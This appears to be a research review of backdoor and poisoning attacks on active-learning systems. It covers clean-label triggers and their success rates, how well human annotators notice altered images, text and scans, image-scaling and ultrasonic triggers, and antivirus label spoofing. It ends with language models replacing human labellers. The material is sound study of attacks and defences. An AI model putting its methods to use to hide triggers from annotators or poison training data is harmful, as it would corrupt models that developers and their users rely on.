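For two sets of smaller images, the researchers report only the harder black-box version. The table gives averages over all ten classes in each set after 50 rounds of retraining. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

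| Data | Attack success rate | Standard deviation across classes | Triggered images per round | Images in the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 12.1 points | 28 | 5,000 |
| SVHN | 48.1% | 8.0 points | 283 | 7,326 |

SVHN had ten times as many triggered images as CIFAR-10, so a shortage of them cannot explain its lower result. The researchers say that effective noise is harder to produce for small images. They also tuned their settings on a single CIFAR-10 class, cats, and reused those settings for every other class and for SVHN. An attacker who tuned the settings for each target might do better.

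ALA provides the clearest evidence that an attack can fail even when its crafted items are selected. Zhi and colleagues also tried a trigger called CL, a small, faint patch. On SVHN, with 0.5% of the pool crafted, entropy sampling selected every crafted item, yet the attack success rate was 10.0%, the same as under random selection. This is probably the lowest value the measure can take. If the test images include the target class, about a tenth of them already belong to it and would count as successes without a backdoor. If so, the 43.7% for stripes on CIFAR-10 means that the trigger changed the model's answer for about 37% of the images from other classes, compared with about 7% under random selection.

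The stripes worked far better on SVHN, but there the selection rule hardly mattered. With 1% of the pool crafted, ALA reached 94%, its best result in any setting, and random selection reached 84.4%. The SVHN test set has about 26,000 images, so random selection would have labelled only about 29 crafted ones. The SVHN model evidently learned the stripes from very few examples.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger seems to limit the attack's success. When Zhi and colleagues put all the crafted items into the first round by hand, the success rate was 46.0%. Entropy sampling came close to that rate, and least confidence slightly exceeded it at 48.2%. The excess may be chance, but the search may also have made the stripes easier to learn. If a ship is blurred and hard to recognise, the stripes become the better clue to its label. Making the model less certain about an image could then help the attacker both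 by getting the image selected and by making the model rely more on the trigger.

### Training the model to ignore small alterations

If the trigger is a small alteration, a developer can try to defend against it by training the model to ignore such changes. Adversarially robust training searches for the slight changes to each training image that would most mislead the model, then teaches the model to answer correctly despite them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues applied this method in every round of retraining on CIFAR-10 and repeated their attack.

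With robust training, the attack success rate fell from an average of more than 60% to 15.5% for a trigger at the strength used before. A trigger one third stronger succeeded 23.2% of the time. The researchers used only 20 rounds for the stronger trigger, compared with 50 for the other, and believe more computing could have raised its success rate by up to ten percentage points.

This is a large reduction, but a trigger that works 15% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can try again with another image. By comparison, a CIFAR-10 model that is 90% accurate should assign only about 1% of ordinary images from other classes to any particular wrong class. Robust training protects only against alterations up to a chosen size, so the attacker can respond with a stronger trigger. The researchers describe the triggers in this test as somewhat perceptible, although the objects remained easy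 to recognise. The defence may help mainly by pushing attackers towards patterns that people can see.

It also makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. The published CIFAR-10 model they used was 90% accurate, compared with 95% for a normally trained model, and protection against alterations twice as large would have reduced accuracy to 81%. They did not run the test on ImageNet because the published robust model there had lost at least 20 points of accuracy.

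### What the attacker has to know about the model

Few outsiders have a copy of the model they want to attack. Those without one could train a similar model and craft items on which its predictions are uncertain, hoping that the real model's predictions will be uncertain too. When Zhi and colleagues tried this, other models selected the crafted items only about as often as random selection would, and the attack success rate also fell to the random level. Standard ways of making attacks transfer, such as tuning the items against several models at once, did not help.

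The paper gives no figures for this test, but its explanation is plausible. Two equally accurate models can be unsure about different images, because the exact position of a decision boundary depends on the details of training. So an image tuned to lie on one model's boundary can be well inside a class for another.

Random selection removes the attacker's advantage in getting crafted items labelled, but the backdoor may still work. With a labelling budget of a tenth of the pool, random selection picks about one crafted item in ten, so the attacker needs roughly nine times as many crafted items as under entropy sampling to get the same number labelled. On SVHN, the stripe trigger worked without this increase.

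Double-Cross gets around the problem by querying the real model. Training a generator took at most about 520,000 queries, or 14 hours at ten queries a second. The true number may be lower, because the attacker does not query the model about triggers that are already too visible. An attacker who stops early still has a trigger that the model will learn, but it will usually be easier to see. Some services would answer half a million queries from a paying customer without question, but half a million similar pictures would attract attention if each had to be uploaded as an advert for review.

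Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also attacked four CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes and succeeded 64% to 82% of the time. The success rate did not fall steadily with network size. They trained a new generator for each network, so these results do not show that a trigger made for one model works on another. Müller and Böttinger's attack comes closest to a transferable attack on selection, but it does not plant a backdoor.

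### Altering items before or after selection

An attacker who can alter images after the system has selected them does not have to predict the selection. An outsider usually cannot do this, but someone at a labelling contractor might. *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares attackers with and without this access. In its experiments, a small image classifier learned over 15 rounds, selecting 1,500 uncertain images in each. The thesis used the existing triggers LIRA, which adds faint noise, and WaNet, which bends the image slightly.

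The table gives attack success rates when the attacker altered 1% of the images.

| Data | Trigger | Altered before selection | Altered after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LIRA | 86.8% | 99.7% |
| Handwritten digits | WaNet | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs | LIRA | 53.7% | 75.4% |
| Traffic signs | WaNet | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 51.0% | 89.3% |

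Altering images after selection worked better in every case, by about 17 percentage points on average. It also worked better in every comparison when the attacker altered 5% of the images. However, 1% before selection means 1% of the pool, or 474 images for the digits and CIFAR-10, while 1% after selection means 15 images in each batch, or 225 in all. The system labelled a little under half the pool, so if it had selected altered images as often as others, about 225 of the 474 would have reached the training set, the same number as when images were altered after selection. The worse results from altering images before selection suggest that the system selected fewer of them or selected them at less useful times. Mendez did not tune the images for selection, as Double-Cross and ALA do, so tuning them could probably close some of the gap.

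This comparison is about timing and does not test a clean-label attack. It used random poisoning, which the thesis distinguishes from poisoning with correct labels, so the altered images apparently received the attacker's label whatever they showed. An honest annotator would not label a stop sign as a speed limit. Mendez describes the loss of accuracy on clean images as low, but on traffic signs it reached 32 percentage points when the attacker added LIRA to 5% of the pool, a drop that any developer who tested the model would notice.

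A separate experiment in the thesis kept the labels correct. The attacker again acted after selection, but could alter only images that belonged to the target class. With WaNet and a limit of 5% of each batch, the attack success rate on the small classifier was 95.1% for digits and 92.5% for CIFAR-10, but only 43.7% for traffic signs. Much of the difference is probably because requiring correct labels limits the supply of usable images. There are 43 kinds of traffic sign, so a batch of 1,500 contains about 35 of each, although the limit would have allowed 75 altered images. The digits and CIFAR-10 have ten classes, so a batch contains about 150 of each. The network's design also mattered. On traffic signs, the attack success rate for ResNet-18, a deeper network, was only 27.4% with WaNet, and LIRA had practically no effect.

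### Why the success rates differ

All three studies tested correct labels on CIFAR-10, and their results range from 43.7% to 92.5%. The table shows how different the attacks were.

| | ALA, entropy sampling | Double-Cross, black-box | Mendez, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 43.7% | 67.7% | 92.5% |
| What the attacker has | A full copy of the model | The model's answers | Access to the selected images |
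| Crafted items used in training | About 45 in all | About 28 in each of 50 rounds | Up to 75 in each of 15 rounds |
| Trigger when the backdoor is used | Same strength as in training | One and a half times as strong | Same strength as in training |
| State of the model beforehand | Well trained | Well trained | Trained on 1,200 images |

The order of success rates fits the supply of crafted items better than it fits the attacker's knowledge of the model. ALA's attacker knows the most but succeeds least often. ALA started with only about 50 crafted items, while the attackers in the other two kept adding new ones. Double-Cross also gained from a stronger trigger at the time of use.

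The model's earlier training probably matters too. ALA and Double-Cross attacked networks that could already classify CIFAR-10 well, so a trigger had to work against what those networks had learned. Mendez began with a model that classified 39% of the images correctly, so it learned the trigger and the classes together. She notes that it is harder to add a backdoor to a partly trained model than to one trained from scratch. An attacker may therefore do best early in an active learning project, when the model has learned the least and each batch makes up a large part of the training set.

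The studies also measure success differently. Mendez tested the trigger only on images from other classes, whereas ALA's 10% floor suggests that its tests included the target class. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the model, the trigger and the measure stay the same. On CIFAR-10 with stripes, for example, switching from random selection to entropy sampling raised ALA's success by 27 points. No study ran another's attack on its own model, so nobody knows which would work best against the same system with the same number of crafted items.

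## What annotators can and cannot notice in a crafted item

An annotator can label a crafted photograph correctly and still see that somebody has altered it. Studies of altered items often merge three questions: whether people give the expected label, whether they notice the alteration without being warned, and whether they notice it when asked to look. A clean-label attack fails if annotators give other labels, or if one of them reports the alteration unprompted. It can still succeed if annotators would have noticed the alteration only when asked, because most labelling projects never ask.

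### Correct labels on visibly altered items

One influential early test measured only how people labelled the images. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) altered images of handwritten digits until a neural network misclassified them, which took changes to 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Crowd workers then said whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. They correctly named 95% of the unaltered digits, 90% of those with up to about 14% of their pixels altered, and 71% of those with more altered.

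The paper concludes that people cannot perceive the alterations, but the researchers never asked the workers whether the images looked tampered with, as David Miller and colleagues pointed out in 2017. The attack sets each chosen pixel to its maximum value, which leaves specks around the digit that Miller and colleagues call quite visible. The 90% result shows that people can read a digit through the specks. The SageMaker test of Double-Cross also leaves open whether annotators notice the tampering.

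In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 participants read short reviews of films and services. Programs had replaced words in some of the reviews so that a classifier would misjudge them. Participants said whether each review was positive or negative, and then whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. The table gives the results for the original reviews and for five of the nine programs tested.

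| Program that altered the review | Correct label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| None (original review) | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

People labelled the IGA reviews almost as accurately as the originals but suspected them nearly three times as often. BAE tended to change what a review meant, so nearly half of its reviews got the wrong label. Yet people suspected BAE's reviews less often than IGA's. A correct label is therefore poor evidence that the annotator noticed nothing. The percentages may not apply to photographs, because a faint change of colour is harder to see than an odd word.

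### Annotators who have had no warning

Asking people about tampering in advance warns them of it, so researchers who want to find out what people notice on their own have to wait for comments or ask afterwards. *CT-GAN* (2019), a study of tampering with medical scans, took this approach with three radiologists, who had two, five and seven years of experience. Software added lung tumours to some CT scans and removed real ones from others, filling in the tissue to match its surroundings. The radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the study, and spent about ten minutes on each.

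The software had altered 60 of the 80 scans. When the researchers asked afterwards, only one radiologist mentioned anything abnormal, some noise where the software had removed a tumour. The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find the fakes among 20 more scans, half of them altered.

| | Without a warning | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Added tumours that fooled the radiologists | 99.2% | 70% |
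| Removed tumours that fooled the radiologists | 95.8% | 90% |

The warning helped the radiologists with added tumours but hardly at all with removed ones. It also led them to call many genuine findings fake, and they had little confidence in their answers. The figures after the warning are imprecise because they come from three people and ten altered scans.

The radiologists' silence in the first trial is more telling, and *CT-GAN* suggests that it may reflect inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in one task miss something obvious but unrelated. A crowd worker who spends two seconds on a photograph of a dog has far less time than these radiologists and no more reason to look for tampering. However, the software was also very good. When it simply pasted in tumours from other scans, one radiologist who knew what to look for identified all ten fakes, but also rejected three of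 ten genuine scans.

These alterations changed the diagnosis, so this was not a clean-label attack. A faint trigger on a photograph of a Rottweiler should be even easier to miss, because it is irrelevant to the label the annotator has to choose.

### People who are looking for it

Colour values in a digital photograph usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers often measure an alteration by the largest change to any of them. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how well 330 people could see alterations of four strengths. Each person saw examples of altered and unaltered images, then judged 50 bird photographs one by one.

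People recognised more than 80% of the alterations of 8 levels and most of those of 4 levels, but almost always missed alterations of a single level. Detection was easier in the test than it would be at work, since each person saw the same bird unaltered and at all four strengths. Even so, ALA's stripes have an amplitude of 50, far above the range in which people struggled. Stripes and noise of equal strength may not be equally visible, but an annotator looking for the stripes would probably see them.

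The wording of the question also matters. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) reports a study in which 130 crowd workers judged whether single images were "natural and realistic". They accepted 77.3% of photographs with alterations of up to 16 levels, twice the strength that Redgrave and Czajka's participants usually caught. A photograph can look grainy and still seem natural, and these workers had no reason to treat grain as a sign of tampering. They accepted only 19.0% of photographs with a conspicuous patch.

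Visibility also depends on where the picture is altered. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, changed only busy parts of the picture, such as foliage, and not smooth areas, such as sky. They showed 35 people pairs of images for five seconds and asked whether the two were identical. People found these changes much harder to see than those of a standard attack that altered the whole picture.

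*IAP* (2025) describes an attack that alters one small patch of a photograph, choosing its position and content so that people will overlook it. The 28 people tested had a background in machine learning, and most knew about such attacks. They saw each altered photograph beside its original, yet picked out the altered one only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an older kind of patch.

People usually notice larger changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that recolour or redraw parts of a photograph, several of which their inventors had described as imperceptible. The 346 participants rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). To count as imperceptible, an attack's images had to average within 0.2 points of the real photographs. The least noticeable attack averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for real photographs. It fooled the target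 model in only 8% of attempts, while the most noticeable attack succeeded in 92%. The model had extra training against small alterations, which may have forced the attacks to make bigger changes.

Fazlija and colleagues invited 599 people and kept only those who passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention, so ordinary annotators might notice less. Participants became less sure about real photographs when the fakes were subtle. Ratings of real photographs averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in the four studies with more obvious fakes, but 0.59 and 0.72 in the two with subtler fakes, where people took about four minutes longer.

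Such false alarms limit how far a developer can rely on annotators' suspicions. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants flagged 60% of crafted items and 21% of genuine ones. At those rates, if 1% of the items sent for labelling are crafted, about 97% of the flagged items will be genuine, and the developer may soon stop checking them. If half are crafted, about three quarters of the flagged items will be crafted. An attack that is very good at getting its items selected therefore makes annotators' suspicions more reliable.

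Annotators also get better at spotting crafted items after seeing several. Göpfert and colleagues remark that people quickly learn the patterns an attack leaves, and one of the radiologists in *CT-GAN* found a pattern that revealed several fakes. But if the developer splits a batch among fifty crowd workers, each may see only one or two crafted items.

### When the annotator and the model see different things

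Careful inspection doesn't help if the annotator sees a different picture from the one the model receives. Most image models accept pictures of a fixed size, so software shrinks each photograph before the model receives it, while the annotator may see the original. *Decamouflage* (2020) explains an attack on this step that Xiao and co-authors demonstrated in 2019. The attacker slightly alters a photograph of a sheep so that it still looks like a sheep at full size but becomes a picture of a wolf when the software shrinks it.

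The attack is possible because many resizing methods do not weight every pixel equally, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Suppose a program reduces a picture from 1,024 pixels across to 64 by keeping one pixel from each block of 256. The kept pixels, 0.4% of the original, determine the whole small picture, but a person looking at the large one may not notice them. If the program averaged all the pixels in each block, the small picture would look like the large one.

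*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that the default settings of some common machine-learning software were vulnerable. The attacker needs to know the picture size the model accepts and how the software resizes to it, but nothing else about the model. The hidden picture generally does not appear at other sizes. For an attacker who is unsure of the size, *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) describes how to hide pictures for three input sizes in one photograph.

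*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applies image-scaling attacks to training data. The annotator sees a clean photograph of a Rottweiler and labels it correctly, but the model trains on either a version with a bold trigger or a picture of something else, for which the label is wrong.

With this method, an attacker who targets an active learner would not have to choose between a trigger that the model can easily learn and one that annotators will not see. The acquisition function would also score the small picture, which the attacker could design to score highly. None of the attacks on active learners described so far used resizing. A labelling tool could guard against such attacks by showing annotators exactly what the model receives, although people find very small pictures harder to label.

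Recordings can also contain frequencies above the roughly 20,000 hertz that people can hear at best. In 2021, Koffas and co-authors studied backdoor triggers outside the range of human hearing. If such a trigger were added to a spoken "yes", an annotator would hear only the ordinary word, however closely he or she listened. The sampling rate must be high enough to preserve the trigger, though. A file with 44,100 samples a second can hold frequencies up to 22,050 hertz, while one with 16,000, a common rate for speech, stops at 8,000 hertz, well within human hearing.

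People can hear other sounds, but only a machine recognises the commands in them. Miller and colleagues discuss voice commands that people hear as background noise. These would be poorly suited to attacking a training set, because an annotator would probably label them as noise or reject them. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) describes a method that would suit an attacker better. It slightly alters a piece of music so that a machine recognises it as the command "Call 911 now", but an annotator would still label it as music.

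### Alterations that change people's answers

Alterations meant to mislead a model can also push people towards the wrong answer, though much more weakly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by random patterns that interrupted their processing of the image. People then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some of the photographs to make a group of ten neural networks choose the wrong answer. The alterations were 32 levels in size, which is enough for people to notice. As a control, the researchers added the same alteration upside down, which makes the picture about as noisy but has little effect on the networks.

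In an experiment of this design, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*) found that the alteration raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the upside-down version. The standardised effect (Cohen's d) was 0.66, or about two thirds of a standard deviation.

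In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the alteration and 8.9% with the control (d = 0.45). The researchers accept that such strong alterations may have covered parts of the picture that people needed.

They therefore ran three more experiments, with nearly 1,200 people in total and alterations of only 2 to 16 levels. Two altered versions of the same photograph stayed on the screen until the person chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. On average, people chose the version the networks favoured about 54% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At 2 levels, people in one experiment chose it 52% of the time (d = 0.18), while a neural network that was not used to craft the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

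Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to altered images in general. In one experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 87% of people identified a network's wrong answers more often than chance, but that figure includes people who beat chance only narrowly. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement was weak and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues' comparisons are harder to explain away because, in one experiment, people chose differently between the same two images depending on which class the researchers asked about.

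The brief exposures resemble the fast stream of images described earlier, so an attacker might cause some extra errors in such a stream. Self-paced workers take much longer and label one image at a time. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors at labelling single images, even with alterations of 16 levels. A 2-point shift between two versions of an omelette is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could change many paid labels.

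The effect could matter more for items on which people are already evenly split, and uncertainty sampling may well select those. Extra annotators would not cancel it out, because the alteration pushes everyone in the same direction. If three people each independently give the attacker's answer 52% of the time, their majority vote will match it 53% of the time. In a clean-label attack, however, any such push hinders the attacker, who needs annotators to give the correct label.

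### What "imperceptible" means for a row of numbers

None of these studies tested rows of numbers, and it is hard to say what such a test would measure. Most people know how a dog should look and can compare a strange photograph with that, but few know what a normal loan application looks like, and its columns are hard to combine in the head. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) proposed a definition of imperceptibility for data in tables, using a bank customer's loan application as its example. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) still found no comprehensive definition and suggested seven properties that an imperceptible attack should have.

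The size of a change is a poor guide to whether an annotator will notice it. If an attacker changes an applicant's income from 30,000 to 60,000, the annotator may miss it because both figures are ordinary, unless another column still gives monthly pay of 2,500. A much smaller change, such as changing an age from 34 to 34.5, stands out at once on a form that accepts only whole years.

A small change can also alter the true label. If a bank lends only to people who earn at least 30,000, raising an income from 29,900 to 30,100 turns a correct refusal into a correct approval. Researchers can safely assume that a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after they shift its colours by two levels, but when they change numerical data they have to check whether the label still holds. An annotator who approves the altered application has applied the bank's rule correctly, and the model learns nothing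 false about that rule, so an attacker who wanted to do harm with correct labels would need another method.

Attackers also face limits with programs and records that they do not face with photographs. They can change almost any pixel and still have a valid picture, but a malicious program has to keep working, so they have to find changes that improve its score without altering what it does. Attackers only partly control some records. A server usually writes the time of a login itself, so an intruder who wants a record of a login at 3 a.m. has to log in at 3 a.m. If a record's columns contradict one another, software may also reject it before it reaches an annotator.

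Looking longer at a suspicious row seldom shows an analyst whether somebody has tampered with it. Running the program in isolation or phoning the customer may reveal more, but takes much longer than labelling the row.

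## Replacing the human labeller with antivirus engines or language models

Few developers can afford to have an expert run every suspicious program in isolation, so most take their malware labels from antivirus software. For text, researchers increasingly use language models. Either can act as the oracle in active learning, at a far lower cost per label than a person. But while an attacker usually cannot choose the labels that honest human annotators give to crafted items, they can predict a program's labels more easily and sometimes control them.

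### Why malware labels come from antivirus engines

Most antivirus engines look for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, such as a distinctive sequence of bytes. Matching signatures is fast and consistent, so it suits collections of millions of files. Developers can get many verdicts at once from VirusTotal, a service that scans each uploaded file with about 70 engines. They usually label a file malicious if enough engines flag it. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the common threshold at about ten.

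Combining the verdicts is harder when the developer also wants to know the type of malware, because vendors use different names for the same malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) describes a tool called ClarAVy that splits each vendor's label into parts, merges equivalent terms and chooses the final label statistically.

Antivirus engines remove most of the limit on labelling volume because they can scan every file that arrives, whereas the expert reviewers in the 2015 malware study could check 80 a day. But engines are weakest on new malware, because a signature exists only once somebody has recognised the threat. Košťál and Jureček mention a recent collection of 3.2 million files whose makers set aside 6,315 malicious ones that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first. An active learner that queried the engines on the day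 those files appeared would have received a wrong label for each, so expert time still limits the labelling of new malware.

### Harmless apps that engines flag as malware

Signatures also let attackers choose a label. If engines flag any file that contains a known fragment of malware, an attacker can put the fragment into a harmless app, where it does nothing, and the engines will label the app malicious. This gets false labels into the training set without access to the labelling system. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) call this label spoofing in *Trust Under Siege*, which studies it on Android apps. An expert who examined what the app does would call it harmless, so this is not a clean-label attack.

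The attack works only if developers collect the altered apps along with their labels and the detector's features leave out the part of the app that contains the fragment. All three feature sets that Lan and colleagues tested leave it out, so the detector learns from what seems to be an ordinary harmless app labelled as malware. A detector that used the whole app might learn to recognise the fragment instead.

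Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged every app, with an average of 13 detections from 62 engines. As a control, they repackaged 20,284 apps without the fragment, and no engine flagged any. The average of 13 is above the usual threshold of ten, but the count varied by only about two from app to app, so a developer who required 20 detections would have avoided almost all of these false labels.

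To measure the harm without filling VirusTotal with fakes, the researchers assigned the false labels themselves. They trained detectors on about 33,000 apps and set each one to raise false alarms on 0.1% of harmless apps. With 328 mislabelled apps, or 1% of the training set, the share of malware caught fell from 85.2% to 83.9% for the best detector and from 54.9% to 43.3% for a neural network. The second fall is uncertain because the network's results varied by more than 13 points between runs. When false alarms were allowed on up to 1% of harmless apps, no detector using the same features lost more than two points. The large losses came with thousands of mislabelled apps, and at 6,575 the best detector caught 71.8% of malware and the network 7.9%.

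An attack on a single app needed far fewer items. The researchers added five altered copies of the TikTok app, labelled as malware, which made up 0.015% of the training set. With false alarms limited to 1%, four of the five detectors then flagged the genuine TikTok app in every run, and the fifth did so in 80% of runs. The detectors' overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer would have little reason to suspect an attack.

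The results were less consistent when the limit was 0.1%. Two detectors flagged TikTok in 80% to 90% of runs after five copies, but another never flagged it, even after 1,000. Lan and colleagues tested only this target, and they made the copies by changing rows of features, not by building working apps, so five copies may not be enough for other apps.

### One engine and thirteen engines

In a September 2026 study, Yang and colleagues drop the assumption that the detector ignores part of the file. Their attack works because an antivirus engine's verdict can depend on a few exact bytes, while a learned detector relies on broader properties of the file. A small change can therefore reverse the engine's verdict and leave the file almost the same to the detector. The attacker must be able to submit files and see the verdicts, but doesn't need to know anything about the detector. As with label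 spoofing, the attack also works only if developers collect the files.

The attack was tested against 13 antivirus engines, one at a time. On average, it made 91% of malware pass as harmless. It could make harmless files look malicious to only ten of the engines, and for those ten it succeeded with an average of 86% of files.

The researchers then picked 60 target files, half malware and half harmless, and added altered copies with false labels to the training data of eight detectors. The attack succeeded if a retrained detector misjudged the unaltered target. The table compares labels from Microsoft Defender alone with labels from all 13 engines combined.

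| Altered copies per target | Share of training set, all 60 targets | Attack success, Defender alone | Attack success, 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

The 0.06% of training data that the paper's summary cites for the 92.1% result is the share needed for one target. All 60 targets together took about 6,000 copies. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed within 0.15 points of its original level on average, and average attack success rates stayed above 80% under six existing defences against poisoning.

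Using 13 engines instead of one lowered the success rate by only 6 to 11 points. However, the researchers used only copies whose labels had already been reversed, so the table leaves out the extra difficulty of fooling 13 engines at once. They also counted a file as malicious if any engine flagged it, so one false alarm makes a harmless file look malicious, but malware has to get past every engine to look harmless.

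A test on VirusTotal itself better shows how a large set of engines handles altered files. Thirty altered harmless files went from no detections to an average of 26, enough for most developers to label them malicious. Thirty altered malware files went from 52 detections to 29, so most developers would still have labelled them correctly. In this test, VirusTotal's larger set of engines protected against malware passing as harmless, but not against harmless files being labelled malicious. Requiring more detections before labelling a file malicious would prevent some of those false labels but make it easier for malware to pass.

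Attackers have good reason to try to get malware labelled as harmless. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware, falsely labelled as harmless, to a training set, where it made up 0.5% of the data. Retraining the classifier on this set raised the share of altered malware it missed from 26.1% to 92.8%. The experiment assumed that the attacker could get the false labels, which the VirusTotal test suggests would be difficult.

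### What free labels do to selection

Neither Lan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues used active learning to train their detectors, so every mislabelled file went into the training set. When labels are free, the developer has little reason to select which items to label, so crafted items no longer have to be chosen before they can be used in training.

If an active learner used antivirus engines as its oracle, an attacker would again depend on the system's choice of samples, because five copies of TikTok among 33,000 apps would matter only if the system selected them. Uncertainty sampling would probably skip them at first, because they resemble an app that the detector confidently classes as harmless. But if the system selected one copy and the engines labelled it malicious, the detector would become less certain about the others, and the system would be more likely to select them. Nobody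 seems to have tested how often this would happen.

### Language models and people labelling the same comments

Language models have also made text cheap to label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with crowd workers as annotators of German TikTok comments. The annotators had to identify hostility towards immigrants and distinguish it from criticism of immigration policy. A language model selected 25,974 comments about immigration from about 278,000 on the accounts of six political parties.

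Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these. The researchers kept 1,200 comments with labels from several workers as the test set and used the other 3,800, with one label each, for training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 labelled the whole pool. The workers and the models answered the same two questions, first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

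The labels were used to train four small classifiers, because a developer checking millions of comments needs something cheaper to run than a large language model. The active learning runs began with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds. The table gives each classifier's macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for hostile and other comments.

| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
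|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 | 0.695 |
| 530 human, chosen by entropy | $44 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.714 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 530 GPT-5.2, random | $0.57 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.703 | 0.713 |
| 530 GPT-5.2, chosen by entropy | $0.57 | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.677 | 0.713 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4.10 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
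| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |

A human label cost 8.3 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about a tenth of a cent. On the same 3,800 comments, GPT-5.2's labels were about as good for training as the crowd workers'. When GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool, three of the four classifiers performed better than with the human labels, at less than a tenth of the cost. Qwen3.5's labels for the whole pool gave results close to those from the human labels.

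The comparison slightly favours the language models because each human training label came from one worker, on a task where workers often disagreed, while the test labels combined several workers' answers. But the test measured every classifier against human judgement, which is a disadvantage for models that judge borderline cases differently from people.

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that no acquisition function reliably beat random selection. This slightly understates the results for entropy, which beat random selection for all four classifiers when people supplied the labels, by between 0.002 and 0.026. CoreSet and BADGE did worse than random selection. The first filter had already removed most irrelevant comments, which left less for selection to do, so active learning might help more on an unfiltered pool.

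The price of labels mattered more than the choice of comments. A developer could buy 530 selected human labels for $44, or have GPT-5.2 label the entire pool for $28. Labelling the entire pool also removes the need to select comments.

### How the errors differ

The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels wrongly flagged about 2.15 comments for every hostile one they missed, compared with 2.13 for the classifiers trained on human labels. The ratio was 3.23 with Qwen3.5's labels, so the choice of language model affects how many harmless comments a moderation system would remove.

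Classifiers trained on either model's labels were more confident in their mistakes. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. Hakimi and colleagues note that moderators who review only low-confidence cases would miss more of these errors. Uncertainty sampling has the same weakness, because if a classifier has learned a language model's mistake with high confidence, the system is unlikely to ask a person about similar items later.

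Both language models made some of the same mistakes. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 found hostility 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 found it 55 points more often. Adding the second model's vote would not have corrected this. Too few comments were about border control to affect the overall scores noticeably, but a moderation system could still remove a lot of legitimate political comment on the topic.

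GPT-5.2's labels also depended on how the question was worded. It labelled 21.8% of the pool hostile when asked two specific questions and 30.2% when asked one general question. For comments about welfare and economic competition, the share rose from 34% to 62%. People given a single question in a pilot test also agreed with one another only slightly. But a badly worded prompt can affect the whole pool, whereas an annotator who misreads the instructions spoils only their own share of the labels.

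### Combining several language models

*Next Generation Active Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) presents a system that replaces the annotator with five small language models. Each can run on a single graphics card, so developers do not have to send private text to another company. A small program learns from 50 correctly labelled examples how to combine the five models' answers. The table shows the share of labels that were correct.

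| Task | Best single model | Majority vote of five | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of news stories | 83.5% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| Types of question | 76.8% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
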